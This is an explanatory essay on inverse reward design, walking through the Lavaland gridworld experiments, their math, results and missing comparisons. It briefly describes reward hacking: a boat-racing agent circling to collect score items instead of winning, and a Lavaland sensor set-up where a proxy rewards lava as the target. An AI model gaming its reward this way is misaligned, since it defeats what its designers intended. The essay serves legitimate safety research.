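# What the Lavaland gridworld experiments show about caution from reward uncertainty

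## Why should a robot doubt the reward it was given?

Inverse reward design (IRD) uses the reward function a robot's designer wrote to infer what the designer wants. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the robot can be in, and the robot plans to collect the highest total it can. Ordinarily, the reward function defines the task. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating it as evidence about the task instead. They tried the idea in Lavaland, a simulated grid of terrain cells where the robot meets a type of terrain its designer didn't anticipate.

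In the story behind the experiments, an engineer named Alice is building a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise those terrains and writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Once deployed, Rob comes to a patch of lava. The perception system has no category for lava, so its classification is meaningless and the reward Rob computes for those cells is arbitrary. If that reward is no worse than the reward for dirt, and the lava lies on the shortest route, Rob drives into it.

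The planner has worked correctly here, but the reward left something out, which is an easy mistake to make. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a traffic controller rewarded for the average speed of vehicles, which could lead the vehicles to block the on-ramps. Designers usually deal with such surprises by trial and error. They write a reward, watch what the agent does, and edit the reward.

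Editing a reward until the robot behaves well guarantees good behaviour only in the cases tested. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a flight-shopping assistant. Its user, Alice, likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts by penalising price alone, sees the assistant pick a $6 flight with a stop, adds a penalty for stops, and gets the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She considers the job done, forgetting overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one while she was watching. On the next search, it books one.

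### States, routes and rewards

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard way to describe a planning problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and, in this work, a fixed number of time steps. In a gridworld, the states are the cells and the actions are moves north, south, east and west. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an MDP without its reward function a *world model*.

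A *trajectory* is one complete path through the states, such as moving three cells east, then two cells north, and stopping at the target. A *feature* is a number describing a state. In the simplest version of Lavaland, each terrain has its own feature, equal to 1 on that terrain and 0 everywhere else. Adding up the features along a trajectory gives its *feature counts*. A route that crosses eight dirt cells and ends on the target has counts of 8 for dirt, 1 for target and 0 for grass and lava. Feature counts can also describe real routes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers with 22 counts, including miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

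A *linear reward* multiplies each feature count by a weight and adds the results. A trajectory $\xi$ with feature counts $\phi(\xi)$ earns $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $w$ is the list of weights. Suppose Alice sets the weights to −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and +20 for the target. She doesn't think about lava, so its weight is 0. The dirt route above earns 20 − 8 = 12, and a shortcut over two dirt cells and four grass cells earns 20 − 2 − 12 = 6, so Rob takes the dirt route, as Alice would like.

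Another map has the same dirt route and a shorter one that crosses three dirt cells and two lava cells. Under the weights Alice gave Rob, the shorter route earns 17, more than the dirt route. If her real weight on lava is −50, the shorter route is actually worth −83 to her.

### The proxy as evidence

The weights Alice wrote are the *proxy reward*, and the weights that express what she wants are the *true reward*. She chose the proxy for one world, the *training environment*, but Rob has to act in a different one, the *test environment*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, following earlier work by Satinder Singh and others, call Alice's task a reward design problem. She has a true reward in mind, a model of the world, a set of rewards she could write, and some idea of how the robot would behave under each. She picks one that makes the robot behave well. IRD works backwards from the proxy and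 the training environment to infer a probability distribution over the true reward.

The inference assumes that a designer is likely to write a given proxy reward to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment. The proxy need not be right anywhere else. Alice's training map contains no lava, so Rob would have taken the same path there whether she gave lava a weight of 0 or −50. The fact that she wrote 0 is therefore no reason to think she meant 0. Rob has grounds to doubt the reward on points that Alice could not have noticed in the training environment, and much less reason to doubt it elsewhere.

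People interpret one another in a similar way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The listener compares what the speaker said with what they could have said instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw this analogy, and the alternatives matter just as much in their formula.

The training environment also distinguishes IRD from more general uncertainty about rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise models the true reward as a random variable unknown to the agent and the proxy as an approximation to it, but its proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. In IRD the proxy depends on a particular environment, and Rob has to know which one to tell whether a zero in the proxy was deliberate or accidental.

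Written out, the probability that a designer with true weights $w^*$ chooses the proxy weights $\tilde w$ in the training environment $\tilde M$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ stands for the feature counts Rob would collect on average in the training environment if he followed the proxy. The product $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is thus the expected true reward of the proxy's behaviour. The proxy enters only through that behaviour.

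The number $\beta$ measures how well Alice designs rewards. She might write a proxy that sends Rob round by the dirt (true reward 12) or one that sends him over the grass (true reward 6). When $\beta$ is 0, she is equally likely to write either, so Rob learns nothing from her choice. At 0.1 the better proxy is about 1.8 times as likely, and at 1 it is about 400 times as likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this exponential form for a person who settles for a choice within some margin of the best, where a wider margin means a lower $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the formula becomes a constraint that rules out any true reward for which another available proxy would have produced better behaviour.

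### The sum over everything Alice could have written

Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a distribution over true rewards, the *reward posterior*. For each candidate $w$ it multiplies the prior probability $P(w)$ by the likelihood:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

The difficult term is $\tilde Z(w)$, the constant that makes the probabilities of all the proxies Alice could have written add up to one. A sampling algorithm needs only the ratio between two candidate true rewards, but $\tilde Z(w)$ changes with the candidate, so it doesn't cancel from that ratio, unlike the more familiar constant in Bayes' rule, which runs over true rewards. The two constants are easy to confuse. A reviewer for the conference that accepted the paper confused them, in the reviews that NIPS (2017) put online, and raised the score after the researchers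 explained.

The normalizing constant can't be left out either. Suppose every route in the training environment ends at the target, and one candidate values the target at 40 while another values it at 20. The first candidate's numerator is larger by a factor of $e^{20\beta}$, although both candidates rank the routes identically. Without the constant, the inference would favor whichever weights gave the routes the highest values. The constant contains the same factor of $e^{20\beta}$, so dividing by it cancels the difference.

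Computing the normalizing constant of the IRD likelihood exactly means going through every possible proxy and solving a planning problem for each to find out what Rob would do. Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2012) called such problems "doubly intractable" in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*. Approximating the posterior well by sampling takes very many steps, and here every step contains an infeasible computation. Exact computation is demanding even with a finite list of rewards, and Mindermann and colleagues cut their space of true rewards from a million to ten thousand to run exact IRD as a comparison.

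Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. *Sample-Z* replaces the full set of proxies with a random handful. It draws weight vectors $w_0, \dots, w_{N-1}$, plans with each in the training environment, records the resulting feature counts $\phi_i$, and adds up

$$\hat Z(w) = \exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_w) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_i)$$

The first term uses $\phi_w$, the counts Rob would collect by optimising the candidate $w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report only that including this term helped in practice. A likely reason is that it keeps the likelihood from exceeding one, whatever the random draw, because no behaviour scores higher under $w$ than the behaviour that optimises $w$. It also requires solving a new planning problem for every candidate.

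*MaxEnt-Z* changes the set of alternatives. It compares the proxy's behaviour with all the trajectories that are possible in the training environment, whether or not some proxy would produce them:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int_\xi \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

The integral comes from Ziebart and colleagues, who worked on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour. In their maximum entropy model, a person takes a path with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Their algorithm works backwards from the final states instead of listing each path, so computing this constant takes much less computation than a sum over proxies.

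Substituting MaxEnt-Z into the posterior lets Rob treat Alice's proxy as a set of demonstrations. In the maximum entropy model, one demonstration with feature counts $\tilde\phi$ has likelihood $\exp(w^\top\tilde\phi)$ divided by the integral. For several independent demonstrations with those average counts, the likelihood is this whole expression raised to the power of their number. If that number is $\beta$, the result is exactly the MaxEnt-Z likelihood. Rob can therefore work out how he would behave under Alice's proxy in the training environment and proceed as though she had shown him that behaviour $\beta$ times. The better he thinks she is at writing rewards, the more demonstrations he assumes she gave.

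One of the NIPS reviewers called this reading a pleasant surprise. Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of human feedback as choices from a set of options, and in that scheme the reading looks almost inevitable. A demonstrator chooses among trajectories and a designer chooses among rewards, but both choices are interpreted through the behaviour they produce.

The swap does change what a large $\beta$ means. In the original model, it means a perfect designer, who tells Rob only that her proxy's behaviour beats what other proxies would have produced. A wide range of weights can satisfy that. In MaxEnt-Z, it means an unlimited supply of demonstrations, which narrows the range further. Ziebart and colleagues show that the best-fitting weights are those whose predicted feature counts match the demonstrated ones. Since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generate the counts from the proxy with this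 same maximum entropy model, the proxy's own weights fit perfectly. MaxEnt-Z therefore pulls the weights on dirt and grass towards the numbers Alice wrote. The lava weight stays free under either approximation, because demonstrations without lava give no information about it, however many there are.

### From a distribution to a route

Rob now has a distribution over rewards and must choose one route. The obvious choice is the route with the highest expected reward, averaged over the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this is the same as planning with a single reward function, the posterior mean. For a fixed way of behaving, the total reward is a linear function of the weights, so averaging the totals gives the same result as calculating the total with the average weights. They welcomed the result, which turns a difficult optimisation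 into an ordinary planning problem. But it also means that the spread of the posterior over the lava weight has no effect on Rob's route.

In the example of the two routes on the lava map, suppose the posterior is split evenly between lava weights of −50 and +50, with the other weights as Alice wrote them. The mean lava weight is then 0, the same as in the proxy, so Rob drives across the lava for 17 points, as he would have done without any inference.

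A planner that averages over the posterior would send Rob round the lava if the prior held that unfamiliar ground is on the whole much worse than dirt, because the mean would then be low. That caution would come from a belief somebody put in beforehand, which is arguably the proper place for it, since maximising expected reward is the textbook rule for choice under uncertainty. But the belief would have to be strong enough to outweigh the shortcut. On this map a mean lava weight of −2 would be too mild, because the short route would still earn 13 on average against 12 for the dirt, and Rob would cross however widely the posterior was spread around that mean. A planner that marks routes down for uncertainty could choose differently. If the lava weight had a standard deviation of 10, taking two standard deviations off the short route's score would lower it by 40 points, and Rob would go round.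 *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) evaluates both kinds of planning, taking some policies from the posterior mean and using the posterior's uncertainty to derive others that are sensitive to risk.

Uncertainty can also be useful if Rob can ask the designer questions. Mindermann and colleagues plan on the posterior mean and use the spread of the posterior to choose the next question. In Lavaland, Rob has nobody to ask, so he can use his uncertainty only when planning.

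Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose *worst-case planning*. Rob draws a set of posterior samples, each a complete list of weights Alice might have meant. He finds each route's lowest score across the samples and takes the route for which that score is highest. In the example, the lava route's lowest score is −83, from the sample in which lava is worth −50 a cell, and the dirt route scores 12 in every sample, so he takes the dirt route. The sample in which lava is worth +50 a cell has no influence on the choice, and the same rule would make him avoid a pot of gold that Alice had forgotten to mention.

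## What did the Lavaland experiments test and find?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD with worst-case planning in four versions of Lavaland. In each, Rob gets a proxy meant for a map without lava and then has to cross a map with lava. The versions differ in how lava appears in Rob's observations. The easiest has a feature that marks only lava. In the hardest, the proxy depends on a classifier that has no category for lava.

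### The maps and the score

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generated the maps at random, favouring layouts in which neighbouring cells match, so terrain comes in patches. They also penalised each map by the square of its deviation from a target mix of terrain, which kept the amount of lava similar across test maps.

The training mix is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test mix is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, which keeps dirt and grass in the same 7 to 3 ratio. Lava is therefore the only difference between the world Alice expected and the one Rob meets.

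The score is the fraction of runs in which Rob's route touches at least one lava cell. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues justify this measure on the grounds that a conservative robot should plan to avoid any kind of cell it has never seen.

The experiments compared three agents. The literal agent maximises the proxy reward as written. The other two infer a posterior over rewards and plan for the worst case, one using the MaxEnt-Z approximation and the other Sample-Z.

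Before the full experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried six variants of worst-case planning on the first two conditions and chose the one that performed best. Some of the planner's success in those two conditions may therefore come from tuning. The other two conditions are a cleaner test because they were not used to choose the planner.

### Two conditions with terrain indicators

The first condition models a negative side effect, which is harm that occurs because the designer left something out of the reward. Grass, dirt, target and lava each have an indicator feature. The lava indicator is 0 everywhere on the training map and 1 on every lava cell of the test map. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' illustrated example, the literal agent goes straight through the lava to the target, while the IRD robot goes around it.

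The paper describes this set-up as unrealistic, and it is, because an engineer who never thought of lava has no reason to build a lava detector. The condition tests whether the method works when the observations are as helpful as they could be.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the proxy in the first two conditions uniformly at random, unlike the proxy in the story about Alice. They don't give the range or say whether they drew the lava weight this way too. If they did, and the range was symmetric around zero, about half of the proxies would have made lava attractive and the other half would have penalised it. The literal agent would then have sometimes sought out lava and sometimes avoided it because of a lucky draw. Alice's literal robot has a lava weight of 0, so it does neither and crosses lava only when it is in the way.

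The second condition models *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives an example from a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the boat to win the race but rewarded it for its score, which was easy to observe. The boat went in circles, in the wrong direction, to collect an item that raised the score.

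In Lavaland, two sensors represent score and victory. Each has indicators for grass, dirt and target, but none for lava. The sensors' readings match for every cell on the training map, but on the test map sensor one registers lava as the target and sensor two registers it as grass. In the thesis, the proxy uses only sensor one. The 2017 paper's text implies that the proxy uses sensor two, but a figure caption names sensor one.

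Alice's weights from the earlier example show how this can go wrong. Suppose she puts −1 on dirt, −3 on grass and +20 on target, all for sensor one, and leaves sensor two at 0. A lava cell then earns 20, as much as the real target, and the literal agent goes there if it is closer. If she puts the same weights on sensor two instead, every route on the training map earns the same reward as before, but a lava cell earns −3. Rob has no evidence favoring either version. A robot that plans for the worst case goes to the real target, where the sensors agree, because it earns 20 under both.

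### Two conditions with latent terrain

In the other two conditions, Rob gets 50 numbers for each cell instead of its terrain type. The numbers are drawn from a multivariate normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the terrain, so two grass cells produce similar but not identical numbers. Alice has no samples from the lava distribution because she has forgotten that lava might exist.

Alice does know the rewards she wants for the other terrains: +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Dirt earns a small positive reward, so hurrying to the target is worthwhile only if Rob can stay on it and collect 1 at every remaining time step. Since Rob can't observe terrain types, Alice has to express these values in terms of something he can observe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways for her to do this.

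One way to define the proxy reward is directly on the raw observations. Linear regression on 1,000 sampled examples of grass, dirt and target found the 50 weights that best turn each cell's numbers into its intended value. These weights also give lava a value that nobody chose.

The proxy can badly overvalue lava even when each cell is described by a single number. Suppose that number averages 10 on the target, 1 on dirt, −2 on grass and 15 on lava. A weight of 0.1 reproduces Alice's values for the first three exactly, but it gives lava a value of 1.5, compared with 1 for the target. Regression can predict values higher than any in its training examples, so unfamiliar terrain can look better than anything Alice had in mind. Rob can still have grounds for doubt if lava also differs from the other terrains in another number whose weight Alice's examples don't determine.

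The other way is to train a classifier that labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and to weight those labels +0.1, −0.2 and +1. The classifier has to give a lava cell one of these three labels. If it labels the cell as target, the proxy gives the cell the same reward as the place Rob is supposed to reach.

Both side effects and reward hacking can occur in these conditions. Lava can cause side effects because its observations come from a distribution that Alice never sampled. It can also cause reward hacking, because numbers that rise and fall together on the three familiar terrains may not do so on lava.

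### The results

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the results as two bar charts without a table of values. The vertical axis runs to 0.4 for the two indicator conditions and to 0.8 for the two latent ones. Readers can compare the robots broadly from the charts but can't read off precise percentages.

The IRD robots touched lava less often than the literal agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that IRD avoided the lava in the side-effect condition. They make a weaker claim about the sensor result, that the robot went less often onto cells that looked like the target to one sensor. The results with raw observations roughly matched the indicator conditions.

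The match with raw observations is the most impressive finding, because no single feature marked lava and the researchers hadn't used that condition to choose the planner. It suggests that the method doesn't need someone to supply a lava detector. However, lava must still produce observations that differ from those of the familiar terrains in a way that affects the inference.

The classifier condition was much harder for all three robots. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the literal agent struggled because there was a fair chance that at least one lava cell on a map would be labelled "target". They say IRD struggled because it is difficult to match behaviour planned on classified terrain with a linear reward. IRD did worst in this condition, which is also the closest to the story, where Alice's problem was a perception system with no category for lava.

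The charts' axis stops at 0.4, so the literal agent must have avoided lava in most runs of the indicator conditions. That isn't surprising when lava covers only 5% of the map. If a robot ignored lava, and each cell on its route had an independent 5% chance of being lava, it would touch lava on about 40% of ten-cell routes and 64% of twenty-cell routes. Because lava comes in patches, the true figures would be lower. Without knowing how long the routes were, it is hard to tell whether the proxy led the literal agent towards lava or the agent just ran into it by chance.

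Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't compare MaxEnt-Z with Sample-Z in their written results. They also don't report how many runs each bar represents, the value of $\beta$, or a statistical test of the differences.

The three NIPS reviewers of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper had raised some of these gaps. One described the experiments as "simple toy MDPs" that were suitable as a proof of concept and correctly executed, and asked for a real-world problem with a reward obtained from a human. Another complained that the paper didn't discuss the prior over true rewards. The third asked what the error bars denoted, how the chart represented the literal agent, and how the researchers had chosen the proxy, since the draft seemed to both describe random selection and reject it.

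The published version labels the vertical axis, which two reviewers had wanted, and distinguishes the random proxies used in the indicator conditions from the fitted ones used in the latent conditions. It still doesn't explain any error bars or specify the prior. Omitting the prior matters most, because in the first condition the prior alone determines how much the posterior samples differ in the reward they assign to lava.

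NIPS accepted the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as an oral presentation. Its abstract on the conference page calls the approach "a step towards" alleviating side effects and preventing reward hacking, which seems about right given this evidence.

### The missing comparisons

The literal agent and the IRD robots have different beliefs about the reward and use different rules for choosing a route. So when an IRD robot stays out of the lava, the experiment can't show how much of that is due to the inference and how much to the worst-case planning.

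A robot that infers the posterior and then plans for the average reward under it would help separate them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected averaging because it ignores the uncertainty in the posterior. That is a good reason not to recommend such a robot, but a weak reason to leave it out of the comparison.

It also isn't obvious how that robot would have scored, because inference alone could have moved the score in either direction. Suppose a random proxy gives lava a weight of +0.5, which attracts the literal agent to lava. IRD drops that weight because it had no effect in training, and the average lava weight falls back to the prior mean. If that mean is 0, the attraction disappears without any aversion to risk. But if the proxy happened to give lava −0.5, which protects the literal agent, IRD would remove that protection in the same way.

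Bajgar and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on a very small grid, with inverse reinforcement learning in place of IRD. Their robot knew almost exactly the reward of every cell except one on the short route to the goal. For that cell, its prior had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, and it saw one demonstration consistent with either crossing the cell or going round. When the robot planned on the posterior mean, it valued crossing at 8.0 and going round at 5.2, so it crossed. When it planned on the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the robot went round. The posterior was the same both times, so in this case the change of route was due entirely to the planning rule.

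The Lavaland experiments also lack the opposite comparison, with a robot that plans for the worst case using samples from the prior, as though Alice had never written a proxy. This robot would be as uncertain about dirt and grass as about lava, and would probably be useless. Comparing its performance with that of the IRD robots would show what the proxy contributes.

A much simpler alternative would be a robot that follows the proxy but refuses to enter any cell unlike those in training, which doesn't require inferring a reward. In the first condition, it would check whether an indicator that had always been 0 in training was no longer 0. In the second, it would check for a pair of sensor readings that had never occurred together. In the third, which uses raw observations, it could measure how far a cell's numbers are from all of Alice's examples. Wherever there was a way round the lava,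 this robot would get a perfect score in the first two conditions and quite possibly a good one in the third.

This comparison is awkward for IRD because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise their results as showing "generic incentives to avoid unseen or novel states", which also fairly describes the simple rule. But the two approaches can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the training map contains sunny dirt, sunny grass and shaded grass, and Rob's behaviour there reveals the values of dirt, grass and shade. Shaded dirt would be new to him, so the simple rule would keep him off it. Under a linear reward, he could add the known values of dirt and shade and cross with confidence. A test map with harmless novelty of this kind would have given IRD a chance to do better than the simple rule, but the Lavaland test maps introduced only lava.

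The score also doesn't measure the downsides of avoiding lava. A robot gets a perfect score if it never leaves its starting cell, or if it avoids lava by taking an enormous detour or crossing a lot of grass. The published charts don't show how often Rob reached the target. If the new cells had held gold instead of lava, the same low bars would have indicated poor performance.

The usual measure of such losses is *regret*, the difference between the true reward of the best possible route and that of the route the robot takes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could have calculated it, since the experimenter sets the true reward in a simulation. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) did measure regret in a gridworld, on 100 randomly generated maps that weren't used for training. Hadfield-Menell's thesis, which also reports the study, describes this gridworld as a version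 of Lavaland with five terrains and diagonal moves. But the robots in that study planned on the posterior mean, so their regret doesn't show how much reward worst-case planning loses.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) included an average-reward planner and a measure of regret in a system that also asks the designer questions. While the robot was still unsure of the reward, the cautious planner chose more predictable routes but earned much less reward.

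## How does the robot register that a terrain is new?

Rob has only his posterior samples and a planner that judges each path by the lowest score they give it. His program has no novelty detector or list of familiar terrains, and it doesn't compare the cells in front of him with those on the training map. Alice's proxy contained no information about lava, so the samples give it different values, and Rob avoids it because of that spread.

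### Why the lava weight drops out

To see why the proxy gives no information about lava, take the MaxEnt-Z likelihood and separate the lava weight $w_\ell$ from the other weights, $w_r$. Suppose every possible route on the training map has the same lava count, $c$. The lava term is then the same for every route, so it comes out of the integral:

$$\frac{e^{\beta w_\ell c}\,\exp(\beta\, w_r^\top\tilde\phi_r)}{\left(e^{w_\ell c}\int_\xi \exp(w_r^\top\phi_r(\xi))\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w_r^\top\tilde\phi_r)}{\left(\int_\xi \exp(w_r^\top\phi_r(\xi))\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}}$$

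The right-hand side doesn't contain $w_\ell$, so every lava weight explains Alice's proxy equally well, and Rob's posterior for that weight is the same as his prior. Sample-Z gives the same result because every term in its sum contains the factor $e^{\beta w_\ell c}$.

The lava count in training is 0, but the argument works for any count that is the same on every route. In a closely related result, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same numbers to the features of every training trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged. Rob therefore learns about a feature only if it varies between routes.

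The fixed number of time steps also limits what Rob can learn. Each step lands on one terrain, so the counts for dirt, grass and target add up to the same total on every training route. Raising all three weights by 5 would therefore add the same amount to every route's reward. Rob can learn from training how much better dirt is than grass, but not how good the familiar terrains are as a group. To compare them with lava, he needs a reference point, a state or behaviour whose reward he sets to zero.

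For the lava posterior to equal the prior, the prior must also treat the lava weight as independent of the other weights. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), which covers Bayesian statistics in general, points out that data can still shift a parameter that is missing from the likelihood if the prior ties it to other parameters. Suppose Rob's prior gives the grass and lava weights a mean of 0, the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.8. If training then shows that grass is worth −0.3, his mean for lava falls to −0.24 and its standard deviation shrinks by 40%.

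A flat prior over all real numbers wouldn't work for expressing complete ignorance about lava, because nothing in training would narrow it and Rob would have no proper distribution to sample from. So someone has to choose how bad lava could plausibly be.

### Degrees of novelty

Lava indicators that are always 0 are an extreme case. To deal with features that varied a little, suppose that Rob's prior for each weight is an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. Up to a constant, the logarithm of his posterior is

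$$\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi \;-\; \beta\log\int_\xi \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi \;-\; \frac{\|w\|^2}{2s^2}$$

The more sharply this function curves at its peak, the more certain Rob is about the weights. The first term is linear in $w$, so it has no curvature. The last term contributes $1/s^2$ in every direction. The curvature of the middle term is $\beta$ times the covariance of the feature counts, with routes drawn in proportion to the exponential of their reward. Approximating the posterior by a normal distribution with the same curvature gives its *precision*, which is the inverse of its covariance matrix:

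$$\Lambda \approx \frac{I}{s^2} + \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi(\xi)), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{reward of a cell}) \approx \phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\phi$ in the second formula is the feature vector of a single cell. The less the training routes varied in the direction of a cell's features, the newer that cell is to Rob.

If $s = 1$ and a feature's count has a variance of 4 across training routes, then with $\beta = 1$ the posterior variance of its weight is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.45. With $\beta = 100$, the standard deviation is 0.05. For lava, the standard deviation is 1 in both cases, because $\beta$ multiplies the variance of the lava count, which is zero.

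Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the corresponding curvature for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with linear rewards. When moves have random outcomes, only variation that comes from the agent's choices contributes to the curvature, so Rob would learn nothing from a feature that changed purely by luck. They also prove that the directions with no curvature are the same for all reward weights. Whether lava is completely new to Rob therefore depends on the training map and the features, not on which proxy Alice wrote.

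Partial novelty does depend on the weights, because the covariance gives more influence to routes that earn more. If the training map had a marsh that only one route in a hundred crossed, touching a single marsh cell, the variance of the marsh count would be about 0.01. With $s$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, Rob would then be almost as unsure about marsh as about lava, even though marsh was on the training map.

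The normal approximation is misleading about the marsh because it is symmetric. Alice's proxy kept Rob out of the corner, which fits a large negative weight well but is evidence against a large positive one, since that would have drawn routes in. The true posterior therefore loses much of its positive side but keeps nearly all of its negative side, which is what matters to a worst-case planner.

Lava is also only partly new when Rob sees 50 raw numbers per cell. Those numbers vary randomly even between two dirt cells, so no direction is completely constant across training routes. Suppose lava differs from the other terrains in a direction where the training cells differ only by noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per cell. For ten-cell routes that cross mostly different cells, the total in that direction has a variance of about 0.1. If $s$ is 1, the weight in that direction has a posterior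 standard deviation of 0.95 when $\beta$ is 1, 0.30 when $\beta$ is 100, and 0.03 when $\beta$ is 10,000.

So a high enough $\beta$ would remove Rob's caution in the raw-observation condition. He would treat tiny accidental differences between dirt cells as evidence about Alice's wishes, become nearly certain of the weights she wrote, and plan much like the literal agent. The unreported value of $\beta$ therefore matters more in this condition than in the one with a lava indicator.

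### Two related ways to measure novelty

The formula for the variance of a cell's reward closely resembles the *Mahalanobis distance*, a standard measure of how unusual a data point is. For a point $x$ and a cloud of data with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared distance is

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Dividing by the spread makes a deviation of 2 units small in a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 10, but very large where the standard deviation is 0.1. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, use this distance to show that a large value of a variance estimate of the form $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ implies that an input is unlike the training data. In their general version, $\phi$ is the gradient of the model's output with respect to its parameters. For a linear reward, that gradient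 is the cell's features.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) examines the distance in trained neural classifiers. Its analysis suggests that much of the distance's ability to detect anomalies comes from directions in which the training features varied little, although these directions are relatively uninformative for classification. The lava indicator is similar because it was useless to Alice for distinguishing routes in training but is what later makes Rob hesitate.

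Rob's measure differs from the usual Mahalanobis distance in two ways. It measures spread across whole routes instead of individual cells, and the prior limits how large it can get. As the spread in some direction shrinks to zero, the Mahalanobis distance grows without limit, so a separate novelty detector could place lava a thousand standard deviations from anything in training. The variance of Rob's reward estimate instead levels off at its prior value, $s^2\|\phi\|^2$.

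Hadfield-Menell and colleagues aim for a system that "knows-what-it-knows" about rewards. The phrase comes from *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), which studies learners that must either predict accurately or output "I don't know". In one example, which closely resembles Rob's problem, an agent has to find the lowest-cost path through a network. The cost of each edge is a weighted sum of three features, and the weights are unknown. On its first trip, the agent finds that an edge with features [1, 1, 1] has a cost of 3 and one with features [1, 0, 0] has a cost of 1.

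The agent has never crossed an edge with features [0, 1, 1], but it can subtract one known edge from the other and conclude that the cost is 2. No combination of the known edges produces an edge with features [0, 0, 1], so its cost could be anything. An agent using ordinary regression might learn weights of [1, 1, 1], which fit the data perfectly. It would then estimate the cost of the path with the unknown edges at 14, when it is really 12, and keep using the familiar path, which costs 13.

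Li and colleagues suggest that the agent provisionally assume an unknown cost is zero, so that it explores and learns the true cost. Rob makes the opposite assumption when he is similarly ignorant. A wrong guess does little harm to the optimistic agent, because it sees the true cost of every edge it crosses and gets another trip. Rob never observes his true reward, and he may not survive the lava.

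In *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2012) extend this approach to noisy observations and use it to learn rewards. They stack the feature vectors seen so far in a matrix $D$ and compute $Q = (I + D^\top D)^{-1}$. For a new input $x$, the learner outputs "I don't know" if the length of $Qx$ exceeds a threshold. $Q$ has the same form as Rob's posterior covariance with a prior variance of 1.

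The learner differs from Rob in using $D^\top D$ in place of the covariance of the feature counts. $D^\top D$ adds up the features themselves, so the learner gains information even from a feature that is always 1, because it is given the reward for each example. Rob can infer only which behaviour Alice preferred to the alternatives, and a feature shared by all the alternatives can't explain her preference. He also has no threshold. His doubt about a cell varies in degree, and it changes his route only if the planner finds that the risk outweighs the disadvantage of a detour.

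### Two sensors that always agreed

In the sensor condition, sensor one reads lava as the target and sensor two reads it as grass. Their readings always matched in training, so the difference between their counts was zero on every route.

Let $u$ be the weight on sensor one's target indicator and $v$ the weight on sensor two's. On the training map, only $u + v$ affects the reward. If Alice put all her weights on sensor one, Rob can learn that this sum should be about 20, but his posterior for $u - v$ is the same as his prior. The same is true of the two grass weights, whose sum is −3 in Alice's example.

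A lava cell's reward is sensor one's target weight plus sensor two's grass weight. Suppose Rob started with an independent normal prior for every weight, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and has since learned exactly what the two sensors' weights add up to for target and for grass. On average, he splits each sum evenly between the sensors, so lava's mean reward is 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. Its standard deviation is 10, the same as for a single weight he knows nothing about.

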